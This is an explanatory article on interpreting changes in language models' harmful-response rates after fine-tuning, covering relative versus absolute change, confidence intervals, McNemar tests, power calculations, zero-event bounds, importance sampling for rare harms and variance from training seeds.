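# Interpreting safety improvements after fine-tuning when harmful responses are rare and measurements are noisy

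## What does a harmful-response rate measure?

A harmful-response rate is the share of a language model's responses to a set of test prompts that a judge labels harmful. The judge is usually another language model or a smaller classifier trained for the job. Developers use the rate to support claims that one version of a model is safer than another, very often by reporting the difference in the rate before and after fine-tuning. For many current models the rate is only a few per cent, so a comparison over several hundred prompts can depend on a dozen harmful responses or fewer.

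### Fine-tuning, and two reasons to report a drop

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then train it further for particular purposes. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) defines fine-tuning as this further training on a smaller, tailored dataset. In the simplest form, each training example pairs a prompt with a target response, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the target more probable given the prompt. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular variant that needs less computation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, often with less than 1% as many parameters as the whole model. The baseline model is the model before the fine-tuning being evaluated, and the fine-tuned model is the same model afterward.

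Some training is intended to improve safety. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that undesired responses fell by 65–80%. The accompanying *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) compares the August and October versions in 13 categories of disallowed content. Twelve scores improved, and the score for extremism got slightly worse. Developers also make similar claims about successive models. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests. But two separate models can differ in far more than one round of fine-tuning, so we can't tell from a lower rate in one of them what any particular training did.

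In other cases the fine-tuning has nothing to do with safety, and the worry is that safety suffers as a side effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this worry prominent in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a benign instruction-following dataset. The harmful-response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Mixing 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into the GPT-3.5 Turbo training data limited the rate to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still well above the original 5.5%.

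Researchers have since proposed many methods for limiting this loss. SafeLoRA, for instance, takes the difference in weights between a model's safety-trained and untrained versions as a "safety" direction, and projects LoRA's changes onto it wherever they stray too far. Such work usually reports the drop in harmful responses relative to plain fine-tuning, not the baseline model, and this choice can greatly change how large the drop looks. In *HyperSafe* (2026), which describes a method that acts while the model is running, LoRA raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%, and the method brought them below 1%. That is a relative reduction of more than 95% from the LoRA model, but a drop of a few percentage points at most from the model before fine-tuning.

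Ordinary fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one harmless-data test in which a small Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% with plain LoRA, and to 99% with a protective variant called SaLoRA. Without the plain-LoRA comparison, a developer would have credited SaLoRA with the full 17-point gain, although plain LoRA alone produced a 13-point gain.

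### From prompts to a percentage

The arithmetic is a single division: harmful labels over responses. Most of the decisions come earlier.

Someone has to choose the prompts for a test set. Qi and colleagues wrote 330, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. SORRY-Bench, a widely used public set, has 440, ten for each of 44 kinds of risk. OpenAI built its newer test sets around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Once the set is fixed, the developer can test both models on exactly the same prompts. But the set is still one selection from all the requests the developer could have written, and a different selection would have given a different rate.

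Next the model responds, under settings that the developer also fixes. One is the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It can affect the harmful-response rate more than training does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless-response rate of 94.67% with no system prompt and 99.53% with the one used on claude.ai. The system prompt therefore cut the harmful-response rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, a 91% reduction without any fine-tuning. So a before-and-after comparison has to hold the system prompt constant, as Qi and colleagues did.

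Another setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next word. Qi and colleagues set it to zero, so the model always picks the most likely word and repeated responses should be nearly identical. At higher temperatures, each response is a random draw. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows two responses from one model to the same hateful request at a temperature of 0.7. The model rebuked the user and refused in one response, but produced racist abuse in the other. A test that samples one response per prompt could record either one.

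Fine-tuning is partly random. A random seed determines things like the order of the training examples, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce somewhat different weights. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation. Fraser and colleagues therefore trained five models for each combination of baseline model and dataset. A developer who trains only one model cannot tell how different the result of another run would be.

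A judge then labels each response according to a written rule. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the prompt, the response and a scoring guide, and it returned a score from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted towards the rate, so a response scored 4 was treated as not harmful. The SORRY-Bench judge labels whether the response gives substantial help with the unsafe request. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) applied that judge and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to the same models. The compliance rate from SORRY-Bench was generally higher than the harm rate from Llama Guard, since a model can answer an unsafe question safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and many of the responses it flagged for Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A judge can also misapply its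 rule, and when harm is rare, even a low error rate matters.

### The number obtained and the quantity wanted

A developer tests a model on 330 or 440 prompts to learn how it will behave in use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap between results on test prompts and behavior in use in statistical terms. It discusses attack success rates, which are harmful-response rates under deliberate attack, but the reasoning applies directly to other harmful-response rates.

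The estimand, the quantity the developer wants to know, is the probability that a request drawn from the distribution they care about gets a response that meets the true criterion for harm. The estimate replaces that distribution with a particular list of prompts and the true criterion with a judge. Adding prompts reduces the random error in the estimate, but it does not correct for an unrepresentative list or a judge that applies the wrong rule.

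OpenAI's October 2025 update shows how widely reasonable estimates can differ. For conversations about severe mental health problems, OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in undesired responses in recent production traffic. On a set of hard test conversations, its automated graders judged 72.7% of the August version's responses unsatisfactory, compared with 7.4% of the October version's, a 90% reduction. Clinicians who compared responses to challenging conversations found a 39% reduction relative to GPT-4o, an older model. These figures could all be correct because they differ in the conversations used, who judged the responses and the baseline.

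OpenAI warns that the error rates on its test sets do not represent average traffic. It estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency. The error rate on a test set made up entirely of such cases measures how often the model fails when a hard case arises. Estimating harm in actual use also requires knowing how often hard cases arise and whether the real ones resemble those in the test.

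Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. It is a *descriptive* claim to say that the first number is larger, and nobody can dispute it. It is an *inferential* claim to say that future patients would also do better, and this needs statistics. It is an *evaluative* claim to say that the treatment is superior, and this also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. "Fine-tuning made the model safer" is an evaluative claim, though the evidence people offer for it is often purely descriptive.

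### Relative and absolute change

The absolute drop in a harmful-response rate is the rate before fine-tuning minus the rate after, in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the rate before. A fall from 3% to 1% is an absolute drop of 2 percentage points and a relative drop of 67%.

| Comparison | Higher rate | Lower rate | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
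| OpenAI: mental-health test set, August and October versions | 72.7% | 7.4% | 65.3 points | 90% |
| Qi and colleagues: Alpaca fine-tuning, without and with 250 safety examples | 31.8% | 21.8% | 10.0 points | 31% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues: an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics, LoRA and SafeLoRA | 6.93% | 3.18% | 3.75 points | 54% |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | 2.73% | 1.24% | 1.49 points | 55% |

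The safety examples of Qi and colleagues prevented 100 harmful responses per thousand test prompts, while the step from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 prevented about 15, yet the second reduction looks much larger in relative terms. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives the harmless-response rates, 97.27% and 98.76%, and describes "slight improvements". It would also have been accurate to say that harmful responses fell by more than half.

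When the initial harmful-response rate is low, relative change looks large and is unstable because it is calculated by dividing by that rate. Qi and colleagues measured a rate of 0.3% for Llama-2 before fine-tuning (1 response out of 330) and 16.1% afterwards (53 out of 330), a 53-fold rise. If the judge had flagged one more response before fine-tuning, the rise would have been about 26-fold, with almost the same absolute change. In another of their comparisons, Llama-2 started at exactly 0%, so the relative change is undefined.

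I think readers need both the relative reduction and the absolute change. The relative reduction can carry over better to settings where harm is more or less common, if training removes about the same share of failures in each, but that is an assumption. The absolute change shows how many responses the claim is based on.

### A running example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model once to make it safer, then tests the baseline and fine-tuned models on the same 400 prompts. Each model responds once to every prompt under the same settings, and the same judge labels all 800 responses. The baseline model gives 12 harmful responses (3.0%), and the fine-tuned model gives 5 (1.25%). The developer announces a 58% reduction in harmful responses, which is an absolute reduction of 1.75 percentage points.

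Because both models faced the same prompts, the results also show which prompts changed:

| | Fine-tuned model: harmful | Fine-tuned model: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline model: harmful** | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| **Baseline model: harmless** | 2 | 386 | 388 |
| **Total** | 5 | 395 | 400 |

Three prompts drew a harmful response from both models, and 386 drew none from either. The difference between the models' harmful-response rates comes entirely from the 11 *discordant* prompts, on which only one model gave a harmful response. After fine-tuning, nine harmful responses disappeared and two new ones appeared, a net decrease of seven. One more harmful response from the fine-tuned model would have changed the announced 58% reduction to 50%, and one fewer would have changed it to 67%.

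The drop of seven harmful responses may mean that the training made the model safer, but with so few harmful responses to count, it could also come from chance in which responses were sampled or which training seed was used. The judge may have mislabelled a few responses. The fine-tuned model may have learned a style of refusal that the judge tends to label harmless, or it may refuse all kinds of requests more often, including harmless ones. The training may also happen to work unusually well on these 400 prompts. If the developer chose the prompts because the baseline model had failed on them before, some of those failures would have disappeared on a second try without any training, because of regression to the mean. Several of these explanations can be true at once, including a real improvement.

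## How much can a handful of harmful responses show?

Chance is the easiest explanation to quantify. Even if the judge labels every response correctly, as we assume for now, the running example's drop from 12 harmful responses to 5 could still be due to which 400 prompts the developer happened to pick or, at any temperature above zero, how the models happened to respond to them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger unseen population and splits the variance of a score into these two parts. The calculations below also treat the prompts as a random sample, and they leave out variation between training runs.

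### An interval around each rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions of the test. For counts, the standard exact version is the Clopper-Pearson interval. It contains every true rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. If X is the number of harmful responses out of 400 and p is the true rate, then

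P(X = k) = C(400, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(400 − k),

where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 400. For an observed count of 12, the lower limit is the p at which 12 or more harmful responses would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the p at which 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving for both gives 1.56% to 5.18% for the baseline model. The same calculation gives 0.41% to 2.89% for the fine-tuned model with its 5 harmful responses.

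Most people instead use the normal approximation, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). This approximation works well for a score near 50% on a large test but badly for a rate near zero.

| Harmful responses out of 400 | Observed rate | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.00% | 1.33% to 4.67% | 1.56% to 5.18% | 1.72% to 5.17% |
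| 5 | 1.25% | 0.16% to 2.34% | 0.41% to 2.89% | 0.54% to 2.89% |
| 1 | 0.25% | −0.24% to 0.74% | 0.01% to 1.38% | 0.04% to 1.40% |

The normal interval is symmetric, but the distribution of a small count is not, because it can't go below zero and has a long upper tail. The normal interval is therefore too low. Its width also depends on the observed rate, so a count that is low by chance makes the interval too narrow as well as the estimate too low. The two most visible symptoms, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position*, are an interval of zero width when there are no harmful responses and one that extends below zero when there are only a few. By their formula, the interval extends below zero for any count from one to three out of 400.

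A model whose true rate of harmful responses is 0.5% has a 13% chance of giving none on 400 prompts, in which case the normal-approximation interval has zero width. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains this model's true rate only about 86% of the time. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, but they spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so few were this close to zero.

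The exact interval, by contrast, is usually somewhat wider than it needs to be, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation that most statistical software includes, or a Bayesian interval. Miller recommends the normal approximation for large evaluations. The choice matters little when a test has thousands of questions and a middling score. But when harmful responses are rare, a test's effective size depends on their number, so a test with 2,000 prompts and four harmful responses still counts as small.

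Published safety results rarely give enough detail to calculate these intervals. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked at nine documents from leading developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. In that result, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had a response worse than a fixed refusal. The exact interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, a ninefold range. Even this interval applies only to prompts, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each one and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

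### Testing the drop itself

The two intervals in the running example overlap between 1.56% and 2.89%. The rates may still differ, since two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference is larger than chance would readily explain. Checking for overlap also doesn't take into account that both models received the same prompts.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, compares two models using the discordant prompts, those on which only one model fails. Prompts on which both models fail add equally to both true failure rates, so the rates are equal exactly when each model is equally likely to be the only one that fails. If the rates are equal, which model fails on a discordant prompt is a fair coin toss.

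The example has 11 discordant prompts, nine in favor of the fine-tuned model and two against. The probability of two or fewer heads in 11 tosses is

(1 + 11 + 55) / 2^11 = 67 / 2,048 = 0.033.

Doubling it, to include equally lopsided results in the other direction, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.065. If fine-tuning had not changed the true rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur in about one in 15 tests. The probability that the drop was due to chance is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible an improvement was beforehand. The announced 58% reduction is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off.

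Two other versions of the same test give p-values below 0.05, unlike the exact test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too cautious and recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Here that probability is 55/2,048, and the mid-p value is 0.039. The normal-approximation version divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum, 7/√11 = 2.11, for a p-value of 0.035.

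The evidence comes from 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test with a 5% cut-off should give a false positive in about 5% of repetitions. The average rate was 2.0% for the exact test, 3.5% for the mid-p test and 4.3% for the normal version. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, while the normal version's did in 29% of scenarios, though never by much.

The running example shows why the exact test is conservative. With 11 discordant prompts, only a split of 10 to 1 or 11 to 0 is significant, and a fair coin produces one of those 1.2% of the time. The mid-p test also counts 9 to 2 as significant, which raises the false positive rate to 6.5% with 11 discordant prompts. Its rate stays below 5% only on average over the numbers of discordant prompts that might have occurred. Either test is defensible if the developer chooses it before seeing the results. Once the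 results are in, the mid-p value of 0.039 and the exact value of 0.065 describe the same modest evidence.

The exact test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than six discordant prompts. If all of them change in the same direction, six give p = 0.031 and five give p = 0.0625. So if a baseline model fails on only five prompts, no fine-tuning could produce a significant improvement on that test set.

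### What pairing buys

If the developer had tested each model on its own set of 400 prompts and got the same totals, 12 and 5, the usual exact test for two separate samples (Fisher's) would give a p-value of about 0.14. The paired test gave 0.065 from the same totals.

The gain comes from the three prompts that both models failed. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect them to share about 0.15 failed prompts (400 × 3% × 1.25%). They actually shared three, so some prompts are hard for both models. Using the same prompts for both keeps one model from looking worse just because it happened to get more of the hard ones.

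Miller expresses this through the variance of the difference:

variance when paired = variance when unpaired − 2 × covariance / n,

where the covariance is large if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. In the example, pairing reduces the standard error of the 1.75-point drop from 1.02 to 0.83 percentage points. The variance falls by about a third, as much as the developer would gain by adding roughly 200 prompts to each of two separate sets. It costs nothing beyond keeping the labels for each prompt. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't recover it, which is a good reason to publish the table of discordant prompts.

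### How many prompts a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. For two separate sets of prompts, the number needed per model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates before and after, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. For a fall from 3% to 1.5%, the bracket is 0.0439 and the squared difference 0.000225, so n is about 1,530. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, n is about 4,670, which matches Kaur's figure. Detecting a halving takes about ten times as many prompts when the starting rate is ten times lower.

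When both models are tested on the same prompts, the bracket becomes the share of discordant prompts (those where only one model fails) minus the squared difference in failure rates. How much smaller this makes the bracket depends on how many of the fine-tuned model's failures the baseline model shares. In the running example, the baseline shared three of the five, or 60%.

| True fall in the rate | Separate prompt sets | Same prompts, 60% of remaining failures shared | Same prompts, all remaining failures shared |
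|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 1.5% | 1,530 | 930 | 520 |
| 3% to 1.25% | 1,060 | 700 | 440 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 | 2,820 | 1,560 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,050 | 28,250 | 15,690 |

These numbers are approximate, and the exact McNemar test needs somewhat more. The last column is also a best case because it assumes fine-tuning removes failures without creating any new ones.

Popular test sets are much smaller than most of these sample sizes. Kaur simulated a drop in the harmful response rate from 1% to 0.5% and found a power of 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts) and 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts). Those figures match a one-sided test, which only looks for improvement. A two-sided test on samples the size of AdvBench would detect the drop about 15% of the time.

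When the test set already exists, it is more useful to turn the formula around. Miller's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a given test would detect with the chosen power:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n].

In this formula, ω² measures how much the true gap between models A and B varies from prompt to prompt, σ² is the average variance from sampling a response to a fixed prompt, and K is the number of responses per prompt. The formula already accounts for pairing, because ω² is smaller when the same prompts tend to draw harmful responses from both models. With the variance seen in the running example, δ is 2.3 percentage points. If each model were tested on a separate set of prompts, δ would be 2.9 points, nearly as large as the baseline model's 3% rate. The developer measured a drop of 1.75 points, which is below both values. If the true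 effect were 1.75 points, a repeat of the paired test would reach significance only a little more than half the time.

In the formula, sampling each prompt ten times divides the σ² terms by ten but does not change ω². In one of Miller's hypothetical examples, with 198 questions, this lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to 7.5. For harmful responses, resampling helps a lot if a model fails occasionally on many prompts, but if it fails every time on the same few, only more prompts will help.

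Low power also tends to inflate the improvements that reach significance. If the true rate of harmful responses falls from 3% to 1.5% and a developer tests each model on 400 separate prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.05 percentage points, so a measured drop must be at least 2.05 points to count as significant. That happens about 30% of the time, and each such result overstates the true drop by more than a third. If developers mostly publish significant improvements, I expect the published reductions from small tests to be too large on average, even if the arithmetic is correct.

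All of this assumes that the prompts are independent. Test sets often contain families of prompts built from one template, and a model that fails on one prompt in a family tends to fail on the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. As Kaur notes, even a correlation of 0.1 in families of ten gives a divisor of 1.9, so 400 prompts provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. A developer who tests many categories of harm at once will also see some improve by chance.

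### When no response is harmful

If the fine-tuned model had given no harmful responses, the observed rate would be 0% and the relative reduction would be 100%, but neither number would be a good guide to the true rate.

Medicine has dealt with this for decades. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published a simple bound in 1983, the "rule of three", and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), a reminder to surgeons in the BMJ, explains it. If the true rate is p, the probability of no harmful response to one prompt is 1 − p, and to n independent prompts (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, allowing a 5% error, solves

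(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the upper limit is close to 3/n. With 400 prompts, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. The two-sided interval used earlier extends to 0.92% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

The surgical reminder applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper limit on the true rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%. By the same rule, Qi and colleagues' Llama-2 result of 0% on 330 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%.

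An upper limit is a poor tool for comparing two models, though. Suppose a baseline model fails on 5 of 400 prompts (1.25%), and the fine-tuned model fails on none of 100. The rule of three gives the fine-tuned model an upper limit of 3%. Comparing that limit with the baseline's observed rate would make the model with no failures look worse, only because its test was smaller. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods this way when comparing medical interventions. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can also overstate the frequency of side effects that never appeared in a drug trial.

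*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against reporting a cautious upper limit, which can lead to a worse decision when someone later relies on it. It recommends a Bayesian analysis that starts from what people already know and reports the full range of plausible rates, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Bowyer and colleagues instead prefer a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, so that only the test results determine the interval.

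The choice of prior can matter a lot when a test finds no harmful responses. With the uniform prior, 0 out of 400 gives an upper limit of 0.74%, almost the same as the rule of three. If the developer instead starts from an earlier version's 5 failures in 400 and gives them full weight, the limit rises to about 1.1%. But full weight assumes that fine-tuning did not change the failure rate, which is what the test is meant to find out. It seems better to report the result with the uniform prior first, and then any informative prior separately, with the reasons for choosing it.

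### The weight of a clean result

An upper limit doesn't tell a reader how strongly a clean result favors one rate over another. Kaur, who works at a company's research lab, APIsec Research Labs, calculates this with a likelihood ratio: the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which a single result could shift the odds within a fixed budget. For evidence of safety from a fixed set of prompts, no result is stronger than zero harmful responses, so the ceiling is the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

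[(1 − lower rate) / (1 − higher rate)]^n.

With AdvBench's 520 prompts and a lower rate half the higher one, the numbers are as follows.

| Rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Odds in favor of the lower rate | Prompts needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 13.7 to 1 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 1.3 to 1 | 4,602 |
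| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 1.03 to 1 | 46,049 |

Someone who starts with even odds between harmful-response rates of 1% and 0.5% should be 93% confident in the lower rate after a clean result. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should raise that confidence from 50% to only 56%, because a clean result would be expected from either model.

A single harmful response can favor either a higher or a lower rate, depending on which rates are compared. One harmful response in 520 favors a rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly 7 to 1, because about five would be expected at a 1% rate. The same result favors 0.1% over 0.05% by about 1.5 to 1. That is slightly stronger evidence for the higher rate than zero harmful responses would have been for the lower one.

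The 13.7 to 1 ratio is correct but less impressive than it looks. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would produce a clean result only 7.4% of the time, so a developer can't plan on getting one. A clean result also fits a rate well below 0.5% better than it fits either of the two rates compared, and the ratio can favor one of those rates even if both are wrong. The ratio also concerns only one model's rate. Showing that fine-tuning *reduced* the rate from 1% to 0.5% still takes the 4,670 prompts per model calculated above.

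### Estimating rates too low to count

When a model responds harmfully about once in 10,000 times, samples of ordinary size are too small to measure the rate by counting. A sample of 500 responses would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. Such low rates are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public test set. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked its most likely next word. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

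Their alternative to brute force is *importance sampling*. Instead of sampling from the target model, they sample from a related model that gives harmful responses much more often, and then correct for the difference. Each harmful response x counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the target model would have produced it and q(x) the probability that the less safe model would. Harmless responses count as zero. The estimate is the average over all k samples:

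estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ),

with h equal to 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. On average this gives the right answer, because the less safe model produces x with probability q(x), and multiplying by p(x)/q(x) leaves p(x).

Suppose, as an idealized case, that the target model's harmful-response rate is 1 in 10,000, the other model's is 1 in 10, and every harmful response is exactly 1,000 times less likely under the target. Then 500 samples from the other model contain about 50 harmful responses. Each counts as 0.001, so the estimate of the target's rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of the true rate. With 500 samples from the target itself, the standard error would be more than four times the true rate.

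In practice the weights vary, and a few very large ones can dominate the average. The method therefore works best when the less safe model resembles the target except in how often it responds harmfully. That model must also be able to produce every harmful response the target could, or the estimate will miss part of the risk. Angell and colleagues report matching brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for rates of about 1 in 10,000 using 500 samples.

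The check is weakest at those rates. One harmful response in 10,000 gives an exact confidence interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, a more than 200-fold range, and the comparison left out requests for which brute force had found nothing. I find the results convincing for rates around 1 in 1,000 and only suggestive for much lower ones. The method also requires access to the model's weights and relies on the judge's labels. It estimates the rate for one exact request at a time, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only a few hundred prompts.

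These estimators can fail without any obvious sign. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the probability that small models produce a particular word, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest words, importance sampling over prompts often found no triggering prompt and returned an estimate of zero. An older method that works on the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which also works on activations, was less biased. It generally scored better than the older method when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Underestimates are usually worse for a safety claim, so the method that overestimates may be the better choice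 there.

Developers without access to a model's weights can estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat with a higher threshold. If one prompt in ten passes each of four successive thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, they measured excessive length and repetition, which vary by degree, while a yes-or-no label for harm has no intermediate thresholds. Their prompts also come from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities can be used to compare models under the same conditions but not to estimate how often users would encounter the behavior.

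## How far does the rate move when nothing important has changed?

A developer who repeated the running example from the start would probably not get 12 and 5 harmful responses again. The error bars so far include the combined variation from responses and prompts, but not the variation from the training run. It helps to separate these three sources because each has a different remedy. Developers can sample more responses per prompt, use more prompts or do more training runs.

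### Splitting the variance

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prompts from responses with the law of total variance. If A is a model's score on prompt x with random draw ε, then

Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]).

The first term, which Wang calls data noise, measures how much scores differ between prompts after each prompt's score is averaged over many responses. The second term, prediction noise, measures how much scores vary between responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

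With a harmful-or-harmless label, suppose prompt i draws a harmful response with probability pᵢ, and these probabilities average p. The first term is the mean of (pᵢ − p)², the second is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and they always add up to p(1 − p). A test with one response per prompt therefore gives the total but not the split. Three models with the same 3% rate show how much the split can differ:

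| Where the harmful responses come from | Share of variance due to responses | Harmful responses if the same 400 prompts are run again |
|---|---|---|
| 12 prompts, every time | 0% | always 12 |
| 30 prompts, 40% of the time | 62% | 12, give or take 2.7 |
| All 400 prompts, 3% of the time | 100% | 12, give or take 3.4 |

On a new set of 400 prompts, all three models would have the same standard error of 0.85 percentage points.

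For a paired comparison, the score difference A − B replaces A in the formula. This removes the difficulty both models share from the data noise, but it doesn't remove the prediction noise, which is the randomness in their responses. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was usually less than half of that from responses. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth, so averaging 36 responses per problem would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-response value.

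All of Wang's data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, so the finding may not hold for rare harmful responses. A developer can check this by sampling perhaps ten responses to each prompt.

The training seed behaves differently. Luck in the responses is independent from prompt to prompt, so it averages out over a long test. A training seed changes the model that responds to every prompt, so it can shift the whole rate. With R training runs, n prompts and K responses per prompt from each run, the variance of the average rate is roughly

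σ²_run / R + σ²_prompt / n + σ²_response / (R × n × K).

This ignores the possibility that a seed affects some prompts more than others. Only increasing R reduces the first term, so a developer who trains once can't reduce it by testing on 40,000 prompts. Its size varies by test. Wang compared models that differed only in training seed and found more statistically significant differences than chance would produce on one benchmark, but fewer on another.

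### One recipe, five seeds

Fraser and colleagues directly measured the effect of the seed on safety. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on versions of two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. Each dataset had 14,624 question-answer pairs. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds for five epochs (passes through the data) and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each epoch. This gave 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment described below brought the total to 150. The models responded to the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

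They began by testing the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7. The results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the baselines, and they varied enough that a lucky or unlucky test could change a researcher's conclusion.

They then compared fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed. Fine-tuning substantially raised the harmful-response rate for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the rise varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the rate was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap could come from random sampling of the responses, which were generated at a temperature of 0.7.

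For a rate near 0.775 on 440 prompts, the binomial standard error is √(0.775 × 0.225 / 440), or 2.0 percentage points. Five scores that differed only by this error would typically span about 4.6 points, and would span 9 points or more about 1% of the time. The observed 9-point span is the widest of 20 at that temperature (two models, two datasets, five epochs). The widest of 20 would reach 9 points by chance about a fifth of the time, so it is weaker evidence for a seed effect than it would be if it were the only span measured.

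On the other hand, the binomial error is too large for this comparison, because it includes chance in the choice of prompts, and all five models had the same prompts. If chance in the responses accounted for half of the variance, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and a 9-point span would be very unlikely even as the widest of 20 spans. The rates also differed between seeds at a temperature of zero, where chance has little effect on the responses. The seed effect is probably real, though usually smaller than 9 points.

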